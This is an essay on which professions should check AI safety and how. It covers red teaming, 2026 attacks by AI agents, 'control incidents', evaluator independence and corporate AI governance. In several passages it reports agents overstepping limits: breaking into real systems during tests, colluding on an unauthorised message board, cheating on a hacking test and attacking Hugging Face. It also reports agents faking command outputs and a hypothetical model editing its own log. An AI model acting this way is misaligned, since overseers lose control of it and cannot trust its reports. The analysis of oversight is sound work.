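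AI companies use the term "red teaming" more loosely. Google describes its AI Red Team as "ethical hackers", according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), but red teaming a chatbot increasingly means provoking it into giving wrong or unwanted answers. This takes imagination and, for some topics, a tolerance for disturbing material, but not necessarily any knowledge of computer networks. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* objects that the practice has become too narrow in AI. Few people paid to write hostile prompts can tell a company that its whole plan is based on a mistake.

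A company reveals very little by saying only that experts have red-teamed its model. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* proposes also asking what the team tested, what threat model it used, which vulnerability it was looking for, and how it judged success. What the team tested matters because a test of a model on its own is poor evidence about a product that connects the same model to a user's email and bank account. Vagueness also causes trouble for lawmakers, because companies can meet a duty to share red-team results with very different amounts of work. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded, imposed such a duty on some developers.

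*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) claims AI red teaming for the security profession, arguing that it is a specialised branch of cyber red teaming, which already has mature tools, methods and practitioners. The paper argues that cyber red teams should recruit people who understand AI, and that AI red teams should examine the ordinary software around a model as well as the model itself. AI specialists would then have an important role, but they would work under rules that security professionals wrote.

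Others want many more people involved. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) argues for public red teaming and notes that ethicists, measurement scientists and product staff have urged developers to accept outside testers. The aim is to cover every way a system could do harm. The paper also concedes that AI red teaming lacks a coherent theory, which in Abbott's terms is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to claim the work as their own.

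The disagreement is about how a tester knows that an attack has worked. In a network test, the team either reaches the payroll database or it doesn't. But if a chatbot gives a teenager advice about dieting, somebody has to judge whether the advice was harmful, and a clinician will probably judge it better than a hacker. The security profession has a much stronger claim to testing agents, because agents' worst failures tend to involve accounts, servers and permissions. As companies sell more agents, more of the testing falls within what security people already know.

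### The attacks of autumn 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and defence within months. In late September Alexander Martin noted that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of security fixes (*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). On 3 November Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), still called an unprecedented rise a "real prospect" (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

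Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported "a marked rise" since September. On 30 November, the American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). These frameworks are programs in which AI agents carry out stages of a break-in. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described a broader shift towards largely automated attacks.

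The agencies agreed that the attackers were doing familiar things faster. CISA said the frameworks do not change the techniques or weaknesses that attackers use. Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the NCSC thought standard good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. This gives the security profession a strong claim to the work, because the recommended measures are ones that security staff already take: patching software, restricting access, keeping logs and rehearsing the response.

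These statements do not show how large the rise was. A CISA spokesperson would not tell reporters how many federal agencies the attacks had affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The NCSC said that the current frameworks are noisy, so defenders may notice them more easily than quieter attacks. Skinner reports that officials blamed most of the recent American technology outages on technical faults. Still, the rise is probably real, because British and American agencies described the same pattern within two weeks of each other and Canada's cyber agency contributed to CISA's alert.

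The attacks do less for the security profession's claim to AI safety than one might expect. Alignment specialists never claimed the job of defending a county government from criminals, and the criminals' agents were generally doing what their users wanted, so the attacks don't show how to stop a model from pursuing the wrong goal. They should bring security professionals more money and public standing, and have already helped them get heard in Congress. In early December Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology testified to two House subcommittees that Congress must "shore up our institutions", as the institute records in Leiserson's *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026).

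Incidents without an attacker are better evidence of how far AI safety has become security work. In the summer of 2026, models built by Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real computer systems during security tests. Martin says that most did so by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. In September, security experts argued that testing and established controls could largely contain such risks (Johnson, 2026, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*).

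American agencies turned that view into guidance in October. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. Alignment specialists would call many of these actions misaligned. The agencies apply the usual stages of cyber incident response to them: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They set out ten voluntary practices across these stages. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls the document the government's most detailed guidance on securing the sealed environments in which developers test models.

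Sixteen months earlier, CAISI's task list had not mentioned agents that exceed their instructions. After the incidents of 2026 showed that agents could do this, the centre wrote about the risk with the National Security Agency and CISA.

A security team could follow most of the ten practices without any theory of why an agent misbehaved. The practices' headings cover monitoring, evidence, shutdown and notification, and none is about changing how developers train a model. One practice is to verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume. People who study models would have to judge whether the same model would misbehave again elsewhere, and they still do most of what Abbott calls inference.

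British officials already divide the work roughly this way. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after two models solved the hardest hacking test the AI Security Institute had built. The test contained no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The institute's evaluators measured what the models could do, and the NCSC told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and patch faster.

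The same attacks could also take routine work away from security staff. Because human responders are too slow, the FBI recommends that organisations automatically cut off stolen credentials and isolate affected systems, and have people review the decision later. In Abbott's terms, the simpler parts of incident response need little inference, and they seem to be becoming routine.

### Harm that sets off no alarm

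The main objection to treating AI safety as security is that much harm has no attacker. A hiring tool may reject older applicants for years while every account is secure and every log looks normal. A chatbot may encourage a lonely user to depend on it. A security team would have no reason to investigate either case. Britain's decision to move bias out of its institute's focus shows how a security remit can exclude such harms as a matter of policy.

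Security bodies could reply that they were not asked to handle everything, and that other departments can deal with discrimination. This is reasonable if those departments have comparable staff and access. But dividing the work can also leave a subject with the people who have the least power to act on it, as ethics staff in technology companies found.

The other worry is that security agencies are used to withholding information. They sometimes have good reasons, since a detailed account of a weakness can help the next attacker. CISA withheld the number of agencies, and the FBI did not name the government bodies that attackers had targeted. But alignment researchers need details of how a model failed so that others can check whether their own models fail the same way.

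Security professionals have a fairly good way to publish dangerous facts, because their field had to settle on one long ago. Under *coordinated disclosure*, whoever finds a flaw tells the owner privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. NIST, NSA and CISA build on this habit in their ten practices, which include notifying affected parties, notifying government and informing the public. The FBI's announcement also listed internet addresses that attackers had used, so that defenders could search their own records for matches.

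The Medicare case shows the value and limits of these channels. OpenAI could report the flaw in the portal to an agency able to fix it, but the agent's behaviour was a separate problem that only OpenAI could investigate. Disclosure rules for software are designed for flaws that will eventually be patched. A model's tendency to get round refusals may have no patch, so it is unclear how long a developer should wait before publishing, or what it should publish.

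The security profession's size may matter more than any of these arguments. Millions of people already work in computer security, many of them on call at night, while only about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety according to the 2025 count. A government that needs people to respond when an AI agent escapes will find security staff much easier to hire. They can shut the agent down and fix the vulnerability it used, but most of them aren't trained to judge whether the next version is safe to run.

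## Who should check AI systems: accountants, algorithm auditors or model evaluators?

After a company trains a new version of a model, its customers or the government may want an outsider to judge whether it is safe to release. Accountants, algorithm auditors and model evaluators all offer to do this, but they check different things. Accountants check what a company says about itself, algorithm auditors measure how a system treats the people it makes decisions about, and model evaluators test the model directly.

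### One release with three hidden faults

A hypothetical company is about to release a general-purpose model. Its rules require a senior manager to read the safety tests and sign a form before any update reaches customers. The company also sells a recruitment tool, built on the model, that picks applicants for interview. Nobody has noticed that 10 of the last 200 updates went out without a signed form, that the tool picks too few women, or that the model sometimes edits its own activity log after failing at a long task.

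An accountant would start with a claim by the company's managers, for example that they followed the sign-off rule all year. In an *attestation engagement*, the accountant formally examines such a claim against stated criteria. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA, 2025) described this process in a submission to the White House science office. The accountant must be independent of the company and either know the subject well enough or bring in specialists who do. The criteria must be relevant and unbiased, allow reasonably consistent measurement, and include anything likely to affect a reader's decision. The accountant then decides how large an error must be to matter, gathers evidence and reports an opinion.

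The evidence would probably be a sample of signed forms. If the accountant picks 25 of the 200 updates at random, there is about a 25% chance of missing all ten unsigned ones. With 50, the chance falls to about 5%. But even checking all 200 would not reveal the biased tool or the edited logs, because the managers claimed only that the forms were signed, and a manager can sign a form even if the attached test is useless.

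An algorithm auditor would start with the job applicants. The auditor asks for records of who applied, who got an interview, and their sex and ethnicity, then works out the share of each group that the tool selected. Dividing a group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group gives the *impact ratio*. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the *four-fifths rule*. Suppose 400 men and 400 women state their sex, and the tool picks 200 of the men and 168 of the women:

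(168 ÷ 400) ÷ (200 ÷ 400) = 0.84

This looks acceptable, but another 200 applicants left the question blank. If they were 100 men and 100 women, and the tool picked 60 of those men and 30 of those women, the true ratio is lower:

(198 ÷ 500) ÷ (260 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.76

Missing data can hide a fault from an auditor whose arithmetic is correct. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that missing data could often change the result in real audits of hiring tools. A thorough auditor would also interview recruiters and look at groups the company had not recorded, such as disabled applicants, but would have little reason to look for unsigned forms or edited logs.

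Model evaluators test behaviour, capabilities and safeguards. To test whether a model is honest about its failures, an evaluator could give it tasks it cannot complete, let it write to its own log, and count how often it changes the record. Testing a capability, such as breaking into a network, requires good tools and repeated attempts, because a half-hearted test would make the model look weaker than it is. To test the safeguards, the evaluator tries to get round them. The evaluator then has to judge what the results mean outside the test. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what somebody claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim.

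This evaluator has a good chance of finding the edited logs, unless the model detects the test and behaves better than usual, but is likely to miss the recruitment tool. In *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute complains that the industry relies too much on general benchmarks. She points out that in medicine, a drug is tested for a particular illness, dose and type of patient.

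### The accountants' case

A team could include all three, but somebody still has to lead the work and sign the report. In its submission, the AICPA argued that assurance requires knowing how to gather evidence and report on it, and knowing how the subject works. Accountants know how to do the first and can hire specialists for the second. They already use actuaries in financial audits, and computer-security specialists in SOC 2 engagements, which examine whether a company's systems are secure, reliable and private.

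Under the AICPA's proposal, evaluators would test the model as specialists on an accountant's team, and the accountant would issue the opinion. In Abbott's terms, which the AICPA did not use, this would subordinate the evaluators. Accountants can propose this arrangement because their method is abstract enough to apply to any claim for which suitable criteria exist. They have already extended it from company accounts to privacy, cybersecurity and digital assets.

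Accountants' licences also give the public some protection that the other groups can't yet match. The AICPA pointed to binding rules on independence, a code of conduct that nearly every state accountancy board has adopted, and an outside review of each firm's work every three years. The AICPA has an interest here, because its more than 431,000 members could gain from the new business, but these protections do exist, and an accountant who breaks the rules can lose the right to practise.

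Finding suitable criteria is harder. The AICPA suggested NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which helps organisations manage risk but sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. An accountant could probably use it to examine whether a company had followed a sensible process, but might have to refuse to attest that a model is safe, because nobody has criteria for safety that are both measurable and complete.

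In July 2025 the AICPA and CPA Canada made a similar case to business leaders in a joint paper, *Closing the AI trust gap*. Melissa Robertson, a co-author, said in CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) that major companies increasingly wanted the kind of assurance for AI that they already got for other systems. PwC had begun to offer it, but Robertson acknowledged that many accountancy firms were still exploring the idea.

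### The algorithm auditors' case

Algorithm auditors can point to their experience. BABL AI has audited and certified AI systems since 2018, and also sells advice and online courses. Its founder, Shea Brown, helped found the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, whose members come from industry, universities and civil society. *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill* (Werner, 2025) reports that Brown testified in favour of a public register of AI auditors with standards for competence and impartiality. Like other restrictions on entry to a profession, a register could protect established firms as well as the public.

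These auditors have also borrowed from accountancy. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes a "criterion audit" modelled on financial audits. The resemblance might reassure clients, but it also makes it easier for accountants to offer the same service.

Software also competes for this work. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, of the algorithm-auditing company Eticas, built a program that automates the bias tests required in New York City. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) describes problems that automation exposed, including unreliable data and the choice of which groups to count. Abbott would expect the arithmetic to become routine work and the profession to depend on judgements about the data.

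### The evaluators' case

Evaluators base their claim to this work on their knowledge of the models. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, made an early version of the argument in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*. She thought that if a company ever released a catastrophically dangerous model, it would probably be because its staff wrongly believed it was safe, or because they knew the risk but feared a competitor would do something dangerous anyway. Good tests would correct the mistaken belief. They would also ease the competitive pressure if companies agreed beforehand which results would require all of them to take precautions.

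The heads of several companies called in September 2026 for outside organisations to work inside AI companies as "embedded" evaluators. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on how this should work. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent and control what they write. No frontier company should own or govern them, give them other significant business, or make their pay depend on what they find.
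- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to reach the company's board directly, and the company should redact their reports only for limited purposes and a limited time.
- Companies should not retaliate for unflattering results, and evaluators' funding should survive such results.
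- Evaluators should get the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

More than 100 people had signed the letter when the forum published it, and over 200 had by October. They included Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency. People from AI ethics signed, such as Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, and so did people who research extreme risks, such as Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. All signed in a personal capacity.

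Many other signatories run organisations that would do the evaluating, so the letter is partly a bid for work. Unusually for such a bid, the signatories ask for access and protection rather than a licence. The evaluators want "deep relevant technical expertise" but do not propose an exam or a register to establish who has it. The closest they have to professional rules is the forum's AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters.

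The public seems to have accepted the evaluators' claim faster than the evaluators have organised themselves. Khari Johnson (2026), in CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, calls them "a new class of professionals". Nearly 30 countries have supported a statement calling for independent evaluations. In September a new AI evaluation group held its launch in New York with United Nations officials. Jerry McNerney, a Californian state senator, said in his closing remarks that people who understand the technology would be evaluating the companies. Johnson also cites a survey in which about three-quarters of Californians wanted the government to require testing of advanced models. Support for testing is not quite support for evaluators, since accountants and algorithm auditors could also claim some of that work.

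### What happened when New York required bias audits

New York City already requires audits of hiring software without licensing the auditors. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or selects people for jobs and promotions. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor test it each year for racial and sex bias. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor must have no financial interest in the employer or the product, but needs no professional qualification. The law also sets no minimum for the impact ratio, which compares outcomes between groups, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

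Five months after the law took effect, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13 (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Some may have had no such tool. Others may have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. An outsider cannot tell whether these employers are breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

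For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. The interviewees did four different jobs under the name of auditing. Some prepared companies for an audit, some carried it out, some advised on how to fix the problems, and some certified that another auditor had done the work properly. Two preferred not to call themselves auditors, because they thought an auditor shouldn't give advice and because preparing clients for audits paid better. Some employers called an audit independent when another of their own departments had done it.

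Even a conscientious auditor had trouble getting reliable data. The law puts its duties on employers, but software vendors often hold the records, and some resisted handing them over. One client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women because half the population is. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that it would be very easy to pick rows of data that gave "stellar results", but ruled out doing so. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

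Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours collecting all the audits they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of the Fortune 500 companies. Some audits had missing data, combined figures without explaining how, or used measures that didn't match how employers used the tool. Published audits may also overrepresent good results. In the reports that Wright and colleagues had found, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8, but employers with worse results had a good reason not to publish them.

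In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reached a similar verdict in an audit of the city department that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit found enforcement "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to most of the recommendations. They work at DCI Consulting, which performs the bias audits the law requires and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

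Most of the failure in New York happened before any auditor was involved, so licensing auditors would not have prevented it. Employers could decide that the law didn't apply to them, and the city rarely noticed when they were wrong. A licence might have stopped employers from auditing themselves, and auditors who chose convenient data might have risked losing it. But accountants would have had the same trouble as algorithm auditors with vendors who refused to release their records.

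### Who pays, and who grants access?

In New York, the employer usually chose and paid the algorithm auditor. Companies also pay the accountants who audit them, but accounting has rules to limit this conflict of interest. Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed noted that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars independent auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Algorithm auditors have no equivalent rule, and several combined audits with consulting.

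METR takes no payment from companies for independent assessments, which removes one problem but not others. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. About 1,200 agents had been using an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a hacking test, and some 700 of them joined the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then investigated the incident and spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

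OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. It also gave them about $400,000 in credits for its models, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The investigators used the credits to run a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

The credits probably compromised the investigation less than their value suggests. METR could not spend them on salaries, and it reported unflattering findings, including that more than 7% of the transcripts contained command outputs that agents had deliberately faked. Still, few evaluators could afford to spend $400,000 on a short investigation, so accepting such help may be the only way to do one. Using a related model is a separate concern because it might share the attackers' blind spots or judge their behaviour too leniently, though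 there is no evidence that this happened here.

The agreed scope seems a more serious limit. Greenblatt (2026) explains that the investigation covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how much the agents had compromised, or whether the company had investigated properly. OpenAI had defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators stated these limits openly, but a reader who saw only the phrase "independent investigation" might assume that they had checked much more.

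Evaluators also worry that developers won't invite them back. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Californian legislator, told Khari Johnson that she had heard them say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Accountants have an advantage here that has little to do with skill, because public companies in the United States must have their accounts audited, so a company that refuses its auditor access to the books faces consequences. A developer that refuses an evaluator access can still release its model, and the evaluator usually has no work to publish.

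Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the conflicts of interest extend beyond access. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traces connections between AI companies, their wealthy investors, the charities those investors fund, and the evaluators those charities support. Staff also move between these organisations. He applies METR's own test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust an assessment materially less, and suggests imagining an oil company in place of the AI developer.

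Bak-Coleman's follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), examines the AEF-1 standard. The standard's checklist covers whether staff work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they did so recently or hope to soon. One person on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks about a job at the company, and the checklist answer was still "No". By contrast, the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous four years as relevant. Bak-Coleman also notes that OpenAI announced Goodfire, a company in which Anthropic invested in 2025, as an embedded assessor in November 2026. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake that Anthropic still holds, but would not bar it from the work for that reason alone.

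None of this shows that an evaluator changed a finding. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures, so the evaluators were more open than the checklist required. People who know the most capable models well have usually worked for the companies or with their help, and excluding them all would leave evaluations to people who know much less. A waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have assessed would be more realistic, as would giving them money and access that the company can't withdraw. In its letter, the forum asks for secure funding but does not say who should provide it.

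### Can a company pass the audit and still be unsafe?

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, gave a more general warning in *The Audit Society* (1997). In Britain, audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors can rarely judge whether patients receive good care, so they check whether the hospital has a system for monitoring it. The hospital then learns to produce the records that auditors want. Such audits, which Power called "rituals of verification", give everyone some reassurance, though perhaps nobody has examined the care itself.

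The 200 signed forms in the imagined company are what he had in mind. Even if the accountant accurately reports that managers followed the sign-off rule, customers may wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

*The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked*, an opinion article in Accounting Today, responds to technology companies' claim that AI changes too fast to audit, but its argument also bears on Power's criticism. Bank auditors test whether the controls over transactions are reliable, rather than checking every transaction. Under the article's proposal, auditors of AI would examine the system that produces the outputs, including the training objectives, the reward model (which scores a model's answers during training) and the standards by which the company judges its own tests. An auditor denied access to these would issue a *disclaimer of opinion*, a formal statement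 that there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion.

This answers the complaint about speed well but only partly answers Power. Looking at training objectives would take an accountant much closer to the substance than looking at signatures. But a bank's auditor can also check the records against an outside source, for example by asking another bank to confirm a balance. Nobody outside an AI company holds a figure for how dangerous its model is. The closest substitute is an evaluator's test, so the accountants' method depends heavily on the evaluators they propose to hire as specialists.

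The AICPA's submission told the government that accountants could provide AI assurance within their existing framework, but the article argues that developers keep so much secret that an honest auditor would have to disclaim an opinion. Both can be true if accountants make only narrow claims about procedure, but those are the audits that Power's criticism fits best.

Evaluators and algorithm auditors can produce rituals too. New York's impact ratio became a number to publish, and a developer could train a model to do well on a familiar safety test. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* objects instead that evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. It argues that if experts cannot agree on how likely AI is to cause human extinction, companies should have to prove their work safe before continuing, rather than evaluators having to prove it dangerous. A commenter on the essay replied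 that evaluators' work had often helped to get regulation passed. That is a fair defence of their influence, but it doesn't settle what should happen when an evaluator finds no danger. As with a safety case, somebody would still have to decide whether the tests were good enough to justify the release.

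## Who is in charge of AI safety inside companies, and what do lawyers claim?

Somebody inside a company usually decides whether the tests are good enough before any outsider sees them. At the few companies that train frontier models, that person has to judge whether a new model is too dangerous to release. A bank or supermarket that buys its AI has to decide which products its staff may use, what data they may enter and who checks the results. Companies usually call these decisions *AI governance*. This overlaps with AI safety, since a governance committee might reject a recruitment tool that picks too few women, but it seldom involves finding out whether a model would deceive its testers.

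### Companies that use AI

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) trains and certifies people who look after personal data. Its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), written with the software company Credo AI, draws on a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries. The survey took place in spring 2024, so its figures are old for this subject. *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), by the consultancy McKinsey, draws on a survey of about 500 organisations, answered between December 2025 and January 2026 by people who worked on AI governance, risk or investment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the McKinsey survey's breakdown by department and notes that the survey did not include China.

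| Department with primary responsibility | IAPP, spring 2024 | McKinsey, winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% | Counted under security |
| Legal | 22%, including compliance | 6% |
| Risk and compliance | Compliance counted under legal and ethics | 19% |
| Security | 5% | 21%, including privacy and fraud |
| IT or engineering | 17% | 8% |
| Data | 10% | 13% |
| Ethics | 6%, including compliance | 5%, including internal audit |
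| Dedicated AI governance staff | No figure | 17% |
| Nobody | No figure | 5% |

The IAPP and McKinsey surveys use different categories, so they don't show that lawyers lost most of their share in under two years. It is safer to compare the combined share of all the departments that mainly check other people's work: privacy, legal, compliance, risk, security, audit and ethics. These were in charge at about 55% of the organisations in the IAPP's survey and 51% in McKinsey's.

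The surveys differ on which of these departments leads, probably partly because of who was surveyed. Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI Governance Center, conceded in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* that talking to privacy professionals "introduces a little bias". The bias may be larger than that, because the IAPP sent its next survey to its own members (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025, *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*), and people whose privacy department runs AI governance have more reason to answer questions about it.

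Business leaders describe the work differently. PwC (2025) surveyed 310 in the United States, and 56% said the teams that build and run the technology now led the work. In PwC Ireland's *Responsible AI* (2026), data and AI teams had primary responsibility at 28% of companies, while legal and compliance departments had it at 12%. PwC sells advice on the subject, but it has no obvious reason to favour engineers over lawyers.

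McKinsey had asked the same question a year earlier, which allows a fairer comparison over time. The share of organisations with risk and compliance departments in charge rose from 13% to 19%, and the share with dedicated AI governance staff in charge rose from 14% to 17%. Data teams fell from 17% to 13%, and organisations with nobody in charge fell from 9% to 5%. Legal departments went from 7% to 6%, too small a change to be meaningful in a sample of this size. The work seems to be moving to people who manage compliance, but not to legal departments.

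Some departments got the work because they noticed it first. At Randstad, a recruitment company, the joint legal and data-protection department spotted the legal implications of machine learning in 2018 and brought in the IT department. The joint department still ran AI governance when the IAPP described the company. IBM gave the job to its privacy office, which adapted the system it already used to track privacy assessments and later became the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. Privacy staff were used to extra work. *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer, 2024) found that over 80% of privacy professionals had responsibilities beyond privacy. This is much what Abbott would expect in the workplace, where people often divide work by habit and convenience.

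Existing law pushed in the same direction. In McKinsey's survey, 60% of organisations said the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, influenced their decisions about responsible AI, compared with 43% for the EU's AI Act. Companies already employed people who knew the GDPR. Nearly all organisations in the IAPP's survey expected to need more people for AI governance, but only 8% were recruiting.

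Privacy professionals are unsure how much AI governance work is theirs. Troester-Falk observes in *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk* that employers often ask them to help lead the work before deciding which part of it belongs to privacy.

The IAPP thinks privacy departments or ethics and compliance departments are probably the better choice to lead. Where privacy led, 67% of respondents were confident that their organisation could comply with the AI Act, compared with 74% where ethics and compliance led and 36% where IT led. But the law was not yet in force, and IT departments may be less confident because they know more about what can go wrong. In the same survey, 49% named a poor understanding of AI as an obstacle to their work.

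McKinsey's evidence has a similar weakness. Organisations that put dedicated staff, or audit and ethics teams, in charge scored 2.6 on its four-level maturity scale, against 1.8 for those where nobody was accountable. But an organisation that takes the subject seriously is likely both to appoint somebody and to score well, so the appointment may not have caused the higher score.

### Who can stop a release at a frontier developer?

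Under frontier developers' published safety frameworks, technical staff mostly advise and senior executives decide. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, describes a Safety Advisory Group of the company's safety leaders, which reviews test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides whether to release the model and accept the remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model with certain dangerous capabilities.

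The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used for much of 2025 gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together. Before going ahead, they had to share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. The officer also interpreted the policy, checked major contracts against it and dealt with reports that staff had broken it. The officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and theoretical physicist, though most companies would give those tasks to a lawyer or a compliance officer.

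Job adverts also favour technical backgrounds. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, at $555,000 a year plus shares, to run the tests, threat models and safeguards behind its framework. It wanted deep technical expertise in machine learning, AI safety, evaluations, security or a related field. For narrower jobs, companies also look outside computing. In early 2026 Anthropic sought someone with at least five years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives to help prevent misuse of its models. Two adverts cannot represent all hiring, but they fit the frameworks, in which the person judging a danger is supposed to understand it.

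Lawyers are involved at higher levels, on boards and in government. When OpenAI made its board's Safety and Security Committee independent of management in September 2024, the committee's chair was Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor. The other three members were a technology executive, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, and a former general counsel of Sony. A year later, the attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened the committee, without testing any model, by making its power to halt a release part of the terms on which they let OpenAI restructure.

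It is hard to tell how much these powers matter in practice. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release. A decision to stop also needs somebody to carry it out, and Carlucci and colleagues found that the published policies had a gap here, among others.

### The lawyers' claim

In-house lawyers base much of their claim to AI safety work on their access to decision-makers. The Association of Corporate Counsel (ACC, 2026) surveyed 1,049 chief legal officers in 43 countries and found that 84% reported directly to the chief executive, 79% almost always attended board meetings, and 64% oversaw compliance. The association calls legal departments the hub of modern governance and risk, and its president, Jason Brown, said that companies are asking their chief legal officers to lead the adoption of AI.

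This comes from an association of lawyers describing its own profession. Overseeing compliance is also a different job from running AI governance, which legal departments did at only 6% of the organisations in McKinsey's survey. But a legal department can have considerable authority over work it does not run. In the IAPP's survey, the most senior person in AI governance reported to the general counsel, the company's top lawyer, more often than to anyone else. They did so at 23% of organisations overall and at 34% of those where the privacy department was in charge.

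The chief legal officers seem to have been given authority before they had the expertise. When asked which skills their chief executives most wanted them to develop, 47% named technology and AI.

### Fabiano's AI legal specialist

In *The AI Legal Specialist*, the Italian lawyer Nicola Fabiano (2026) argues that existing jobs cannot simply be extended to cover AI. Fabiano says data-protection officers, privacy lawyers and compliance officers have taken on the new work, "sometimes uncritically". The GDPR requires many organisations to appoint a data-protection officer, but that officer's mandate covers only personal data. The AI Act regulates an AI system that helps run a water supply, even though the system may use no personal data.

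Compliance officers turn rules into procedures, but Fabiano thinks somebody must first establish what the rules mean. The new certificates in AI governance don't solve this problem, because they are open to risk managers and IT staff for whom law is one skill among several.

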